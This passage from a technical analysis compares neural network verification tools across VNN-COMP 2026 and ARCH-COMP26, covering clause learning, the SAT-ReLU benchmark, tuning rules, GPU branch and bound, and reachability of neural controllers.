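The comparison still does not test clause learning, because both versions learned clauses. Restarting also changes the order of the splits, which alone can help if the first choices were bad. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would do little for a tool that discards everything it has learned, but they did not test one. And α,β-CROWN proved all 60 properties without learning clauses, although its developers had tuned it for years.

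They also compared NeuralSAT with other tools on four older benchmarks. The table shows how many properties each tool proved, with a dash where a tool could not handle the benchmark.

| | ACAS Xu | MNIST_fc | CIFAR2020 | Residual networks | The 60 difficult properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 56 | 148 | 49 | 60 |
| NeuralSAT | 137 | 34 | 144 | 38 | 58 |
| MN-BaB | 105 | 36 | 145 | 34 | 47 |
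| nnenum | 139 | 39 | 50 | – | – |
| Marabou (2021) | 138 | 35 | – | – | – |

On the two benchmarks that both NeuralSAT and Marabou could handle, Marabou proved 173 properties and NeuralSAT 171, so clause learning brought no visible advantage there. Duong and colleagues conclude that clause learning lets NeuralSAT scale to larger networks that Marabou could not handle, but on those networks NeuralSAT also had bounds computed on a GPU, and either could explain its results.

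Marabou stopped with errors on the CIFAR2020 networks instead of running out of time, so its missing results are not clear evidence about its search either. In the 2021 competition it had proved 39 of 72 properties of two residual networks for small colour photographs, so it could verify some properties of networks of that kind.

### Logic problems turned into networks

The SAT-ReLU benchmark seems well suited to logical solvers. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, one of the organisers, created it to check verifiers for bugs, using problems with known answers. It contains 100 random formulas of propositional logic, half of them satisfiable. Each is a 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses with three literals each, such as "p or q or not r". A formula has v variables and c clauses, where v is between 2 and 100 and c is between v and 5v. The corresponding network has v inputs, c + 2v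 hidden ReLUs and two outputs.

The following encoding has exactly that many ReLUs, although the benchmark's own weights may differ. Each input lies between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause "p or q or not r" becomes

ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)) = ReLU(r − p − q),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these terms, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output, y₂, adds up

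ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

over all the variables x. This term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Linear bounds alone cannot rule out a solution to any of these formulas. If every input x is 0.5, each clause ReLU receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and returns 0, so y₁ is 1. The input of ReLU(2x − 1) ranges from −1 to 1, and the chord that bounds this ReLU from above is x. The relaxed problem therefore allows each term of y₂ to be x − x = 0. Even a linear program would have this false solution for every formula, satisfiable or not.

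Splitting on ReLU(2x − 1) solves the problem, because y₂ ≤ 0 then requires x = 0 if the neuron is inactive and x = 1 if it is active, so splitting it is the same as choosing a truth value. Once two literals of a clause are false, the linear constraints force the third to be true, which is the basic inference step of a SAT solver. An ordinary branch and bound tool with good linear constraints would therefore behave like a simple SAT solver that does not learn clauses.

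This was enough in 2026, when α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright each solved all 100 instances. Of these four, only NeuralSAT comes from the SMT tradition. Among the others, CORA proved all 50 unsatisfiable cases, PyRAT 39, nnenum 3 and NNV none. SuperSimple, which never splits, reported 31 correct proofs but also received 14 penalties. Under the encoding above, linear bounds without splitting could not prove any formula unsatisfiable if its clauses each contain three different variables, so some of SuperSimple's correct proofs may have been errors that happened to give the right answer.

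The result is weak evidence about large logical problems. A modern SAT solver solves a random formula with 100 variables almost instantly, and can often handle industrial formulas with millions. The work needed to refute random formulas grows exponentially with their size, so success at 100 variables does not imply success at 1,000. Random formulas also lack the regularities that make learned clauses useful in industrial problems. Duong, Xu and colleagues argue that the clauses from neural network verification resemble those from industrial problems. If so, SAT-ReLU may understate the value of learned clauses.

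No ordinary SAT solver took part because the competition gives tools a network with real-valued inputs and a property about its outputs, whereas a SAT solver takes a propositional formula. To enter one, someone would have to write a program that recovers the original formula from the network's weights, and the entry could earn at most 100 of 2,400 points. In the 2026 contest, SobolBox used the SMT solver Z3, but only to read the input ranges and check its estimated output bounds.

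Binarised networks, in which each weight or neuron can take only two values, would be a more realistic test. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, point out that such networks remain compatible with SAT solvers. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark uses three of them, one with about a million parameters, all binary. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the benchmark's 45 properties. That left at most nine that could have been true, which a specialised logical solver might have settled.

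### When one side stops entering

The competition has not compared an exact solver like Marabou with the leading tools since 2024. The benchmarks and rival tools have changed since then, so Marabou's 63% of the winner's total does not show what it would score now. NeuralSAT was the only tool using conflict learning in 2026, and it ran year-old code, so that year's results do not reflect recent progress in logical search either.

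A missing tool can also make the pattern among the remaining ones look stronger. All of the top eight tools in 2026 used GPUs, but the CPU solver that had placed third in the original 2024 ranking did not compete. Its absence would be indirect evidence for the GPU tools if its team stayed away because it expected to lose, but not if the team lacked time or money.

The scoring may also give such a team little reason to return. An UNSAT answer that Marabou backs with a checkable proof earns the same ten points as one without a proof. Ladner and colleagues name requiring proofs as a longer-term goal, and that change would directly reward solvers that can produce them.

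Anyone with a suitable server could fill the gap without waiting for another competition, by running the current version of Marabou on the 2026 instances. The organisers have published the benchmarks and the evaluation platform.

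## Separating the method from tuning and engineering

Running Marabou on the 2026 instances would still compare whole programs, each with its own settings and history of bug fixes. α,β-CROWN's wins are evidence for its method only to the extent that its settings and code quality don't explain them. These other influences are hard to measure, but the rules on tuning, four of the 2026 entries and a separate contest on control systems give some indication of their size.

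### What teams may tune

Many of the best tools contain several methods. A tool may split inputs or neurons, run a short or long attack, and call an exact solver or not, and each option has further settings. Teams may choose these settings for each benchmark. According to Brix and colleagues, by 2022 teams could in practice also choose them for each network, by having the tool set them based on the network's statistics.

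As a made-up example, suppose a tool's first mode solves 80 of 100 instances on one network and 20 of 100 on another, while its second mode solves 30 and 90. With a single mode for both networks, the tool solves at most 120 instances. With the better mode for each, it solves 170, but someone who brings a third network does not know which mode to use.

Tuning lets teams show the best their tools can do, but Brix and colleagues see two drawbacks. First, performance can vary a lot with the settings, which are hard to choose without knowing the tool well because there are so many and they interact. Second, progress is hard to measure, because if a team has optimised its tool for one year's benchmarks, its results on another year's are a poor measure of how far the field has come. They suggested restricting tuning, and in 2026 Ladner and colleagues still listed less tuning among the ideas for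 future editions.

The 2026 teams differed in how much they tuned their tools. NNV's team tailored its approach to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's team says its tool needs no tuning. α,β-CROWN won, but its team publishes the competition entry separately from the main version of the tool and asks people to use the entry only for reproducing the results.

NeuralSAT proved 1,639 properties in the regular track, 83% as many as α,β-CROWN, so a tool can get fairly close to the winner without special settings. But the two tools differ in much more than tuning. It would be better to compare α,β-CROWN with itself under different settings, and the Challenging Certified Training benchmark allows something close to that. In Kaulen's preliminary test, the tool's standard configuration solved 42 of the 60 instances within 1,000 seconds. In the competition it solved 38, with an average time limit of six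 minutes. If the team used special settings here, they did not take the tool far beyond what the standard ones achieve with more time. But the benchmark consists of six similar image classifiers, and tuning may matter more on unusual networks such as the power-grid models.

Kaulen and Holger Hoos also wrote a paper on configuring α,β-CROWN automatically, which appeared in 2026 at the symposium that hosts the competition. In automatic configuration, a program tries many combinations of settings on training instances and keeps the best one. The organisers could reduce the influence of manual tuning by giving every tool the same number of hours of automatic configuration, then testing it on networks its developers had never seen.

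### Bounds without any splitting

Kaulen's SuperSimple tries an attack and then linear bounds, without splitting, which makes it useful for measuring what the more elaborate parts of a verifier add. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both use the auto_LiRPA library, so they start from much the same bounding code.

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, so a standard attack is enough to find most of them. SuperSimple proved only 27% as many properties. Of its 544 proofs, 194 came from three benchmarks (malware, slanted digits and the CORA team's image classifiers), on which α,β-CROWN proved 210. On the other 21 benchmarks, SuperSimple proved 350 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,772.

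The lack of splitting can't explain the whole gap. SuperSimple settled no instances on eight benchmarks, including Collins's on aircraft maintenance. On that benchmark, SobolBox found all 17 counterexamples by sampling and local search, using the same type of machine. A working attack should have found at least some of them, so SuperSimple probably failed there for technical reasons. Excluding the eight benchmarks, which supplied 375 of α,β-CROWN's proofs, raises SuperSimple's share from 27% to 34%. It would be even higher without the image benchmarks from which the α,β-CROWN team had removed everything that plain CROWN could prove.

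α,β-CROWN also had a GPU, cutting planes and an exact solver, none of which SuperSimple used. The difference between them therefore measures the combined value of everything α,β-CROWN does after its first bounds. Kaulen says SuperSimple can run on a GPU too, so a second run on the winner's type of machine would at least remove the difference in hardware.

### Splitting with weak and strong bounds

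Agate is nearly the opposite of SuperSimple. It runs on a GPU and splits the input range, but its bounds are plain intervals. The small network h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), with the property h(x) ≤ 0.6 for x between −1 and 1, illustrates the cost. On a piece [a, b] of the input range, intervals give the upper limit

ReLU(b) − 2·ReLU(a − 0.5).

If the tool keeps halving the range wherever this limit exceeds 0.6, it ends up with six pieces:

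[−1, 0], [0, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5625], [0.5625, 0.625], [0.625, 0.75] and [0.75, 1].

With linear bounds, the first two halves were enough. Tripling the number of pieces matters little with one input, but tripling it for each of five inputs would multiply the total by 3⁵ = 243.

Bright reimplements the published GPU methods behind α,β-CROWN. It uses splitting, computes good bounds, and can pass subproblems to a mixed-integer solver. Its narrow coverage follows Brix and colleagues' advice that new teams start with fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks.

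All these tools returned answers on seven of the benchmarks, so they can be compared on those. The table gives the number of properties proved, calculated from Ladner and colleagues' results. "Other four" combines LinearizeNN, ReluSplitter, SAT-ReLU and the CORA team's image classifiers.

| | ACAS Xu | safeNLP | Malware | Other four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate: interval bounds, splitting, GPU | 85 | 162 | 0 | 1 | 248 |
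| SuperSimple: linear bounds, no splitting, CPU | 54 | 161 | 120 | 94 | 429 |
| Bright: linear bounds, splitting, GPU | 133 | 278 | 120 | 190 | 721 |
| Vibecheck: several kinds of bounds, splitting, GPU | 139 | 418 | 121 | 230 | 908 |
| α,β-CROWN: linear bounds, cutting planes, splitting, GPU | 139 | 418 | 121 | 230 | 908 |

Agate beat SuperSimple only on networks with few inputs. On ACAS Xu, with five inputs, splitting made up for Agate's weak bounds. On safeNLP, with 30 inputs, the two tools tied. On the malware networks, which take about 4,000 inputs, Agate proved nothing, while SuperSimple matched Bright without splitting. So a GPU and a splitting procedure add little on networks with many inputs unless the bounds are good. Agate was an early version by a single developer, though, and a more polished tool with the same design might do better.

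The penalties behind Agate's official score of 0 mostly fit David Shriver's account of a bug in its counterexample files. Agate received 661 penalties on safeNLP, where the best tools found 662 counterexamples, and 46 on ACAS Xu, where they found 47.

If α,β-CROWN's proofs are right, however, the bug did not cause all of Agate's errors. On cGAN, ml4acopf and NN4Sys, Agate received more penalties than there can be false properties, so at least 14 of its 955 penalties must be for counterexamples to properties that α,β-CROWN proved. If those 14 still counted as errors and all the other penalized counterexamples had been valid, Agate would have scored about 436 points and still finished last, just behind SobolBox.

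Bright is the better test of the method. On the seven benchmarks, α,β-CROWN completed 479 more proofs than SuperSimple, and Bright completed 292 more than SuperSimple, or 61% of that gap. A fairly direct implementation of published methods can therefore close most of the gap between a simple bounding tool and the winner, although the GPU also contributes to the 61%.

The remaining gap of 187 proofs is harder to explain. safeNLP accounts for 140 of them and ReluSplitter for 38. A fixed delay on each instance may be one reason for the shortfall on safeNLP, where the time limit is 20 seconds. On the first 46 ACAS Xu instances, every proof Bright completed took at least 11 seconds, while α,β-CROWN completed one in 1.5 seconds. Bright is written in JAX, a numerical library that can compile code just before running it, and compilation may account for part of the delay. But NeuralSAT had a similar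 delay on ACAS Xu and still proved 390 properties on safeNLP, so Bright probably also has a slower search or looser bounds.

Bright's results are also evidence that GPU-batched branch and bound doesn't guarantee success. On the 11 benchmarks its developers chose to enter, Bright proved 1,026 properties, compared with 1,112 for PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, and 1,182 for NeuralSAT, which learns from conflicts. Bright supports all the networks in this comparison, so gaps in coverage can't explain its lower total. Teams that start with this method still have a lot of work to do before they overtake mature tools built differently.

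### Vibecheck and the cost of catching up

A team can do that work quickly. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built Vibecheck, the runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they had the AI write the code.

Vibecheck combines zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, bound propagation with optimised slopes, and a GPU branch and bound solver that its developers call "maybe new".

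On Bright's 11 benchmarks, Vibecheck proved 1,285 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,287. The tools are of the same general type, but different teams entered them independently. α,β-CROWN had been winning the competition since 2021, while Vibecheck was new. Their similar results are the strongest evidence that α,β-CROWN's success does not depend on something only its own team can do, and they weaken the explanation that years of tuning and development gave it a lead no newcomer could match.

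It is weaker evidence that the method was easy to develop. By 2026, α,β-CROWN's code and the papers behind it were public, and a new team could check its answers against public benchmarks and results from earlier years. Bak had also helped organise the competition since 2021 and develops nnenum, so he knew the benchmarks, the file formats and the usual sources of error. Two months may be enough to catch up with a published method, but α,β-CROWN's developers and others spent years working out which techniques were worth implementing.

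nnenum offers a rough check on the developers' own influence. Bak and Wehbe worked on both tools in 2026, and nnenum, which runs on a CPU and relies on star sets, proved 683 properties to Vibecheck's 1,947. On three benchmarks of relatively small networks (ACAS Xu, Collins's and LinearizeNN), each tool proved the same 243 properties. On safeNLP, nnenum proved 262 and Vibecheck 418. Skilled developers were evidently not enough to make nnenum competitive overall. The comparison still mixes several causes, since nnenum supports fewer kinds of network and Vibecheck uses star sets too.

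Vibecheck combines several techniques, so its results also don't isolate the effect of GPU-batched branch and bound. Bak and Wehbe list these techniques, but the contest tested them only together. Switching off the zonotopes, the exact solver and the GPU search one at a time would show how much each contributed.

A comparable experiment with logical search would be even more informative. If a programming agent can help two people build a near-winning numerical tool in two months, it could also help build a solver that combines conflict learning with modern bounds. If a team had entered such a solver alongside NeuralSAT in 2026, its result would have helped show whether logical tools fell behind because of their method or because fewer people had worked on them.

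### Networks that control physical systems

ARCH-COMP, another annual contest, has a category that compares some of the same techniques on neural networks that control physical systems. A workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems runs it as a friendly competition, without a ranking. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, which had 12 benchmarks and four tools.

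In most of these problems, a network receives the state of a system, such as a quadrotor, at fixed intervals and sets a control input. Differential equations describe how the system moves until the next reading. A tool has to compute a set that contains every state the system could reach, and show that this set avoids unsafe states or reaches a target.

Small errors can grow quickly because each step starts from the set computed in the previous one. Suppose the state x starts between −1 and 1, the network outputs u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. The true state halves at every step. A tool that bounds x and u separately puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5, and its bounds widen by 50% at every step. After ten steps it allows values up to about 58, while the true state is within 0.001 of zero. Tracking how x and u depend on each other matters even more over repeated steps than in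 a single pass through a network.

Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang, who lead the α,β-CROWN team, entered CROWN-Reach. It bounds the network with auto_LiRPA, follows the differential equations with Taylor models (polynomials with a guaranteed error bound), and splits the set of starting states. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved version of zonotopes. JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes.

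The fourth tool, immrax, also uses CROWN bounds, but it assumes that the network adjusts its output continuously. It therefore solves a slightly different problem, and on the single pendulum it found a violation where the other three tools proved the property.

All four tools ran on the same server, which had a 64-core processor and no listed GPU. The table gives running times in seconds for some of the properties the tools proved.

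| | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | not proved | 67 | 825 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 | 135 | not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | not proved |

CORA and CROWN-Reach performed about equally. Of the 23 instances that CORA attempted, CROWN-Reach settled 21 and CORA settled 20. CORA's count excludes one instance that it proved only for a smaller set of starting states. Eight of the instances come from one aircraft benchmark, and both tools settled each of them in under half a second. Of the other 12 that both settled, CROWN-Reach was faster on seven and CORA on five. In VNN-COMP the same year, CORA scored only 45% as many points as α,β-CROWN.

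Splitting the starting states into many boxes helped CROWN-Reach on some problems but was slow on others. On the double pendulum, it used 225 boxes and succeeded where CORA failed. On the quadrotor, it needed 1,024 boxes and 58 minutes, about 100 times as long as CORA. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only for a starting region a hundredth as wide in each direction. CORA's polynomial zonotopes probably suit the quadrotor better because they can represent curved relations between its variables.

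These results are compatible with VNN-COMP's because the conditions differ in ways that remove much of α,β-CROWN's advantage. The control networks have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so bounding them quickly matters less. CROWN-Reach can bound networks on a GPU, but it always computes its Taylor models on the CPU. It is also a separate program from α,β-CROWN, and its weakness on the quadrotor may come from how it handles the differential equations. No solver in the SMT tradition took part, so the contest compares numerical methods only with one another.

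ARCH-COMP does not remove the influence of tuning. CORA's developers adjusted its parameters on every benchmark, and JuliaReach's developers chose different error tolerances and numbers of pieces for different problems. The choice of network also affects the results. The two navigation controllers perform the same task, but the robust one was produced by set-based training, which CORA's developers introduced. CORA verified the robust controller 181 times faster than the standard one, while CROWN-Reach verified it only six times faster. A network's training can therefore heavily favour one tool, and the α,β-CROWN team's training method may similarly favour its own tool in VNN-COMP.

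JuliaReach's progress since 2025 shows unusually directly what engineering can do. The contest reused all 12 benchmarks and the same hardware, and JuliaReach's developers had reorganised their libraries after compiler changes slowed the old code. Its time fell from 232 to 66 seconds on one benchmark and from 40 to 14 minutes on another, while the properties it could settle stayed essentially the same. In VNN-COMP, where many instances have a limit of 100 seconds or less, a speed-up of that size could earn points on instances that would otherwise time out, without any new method.
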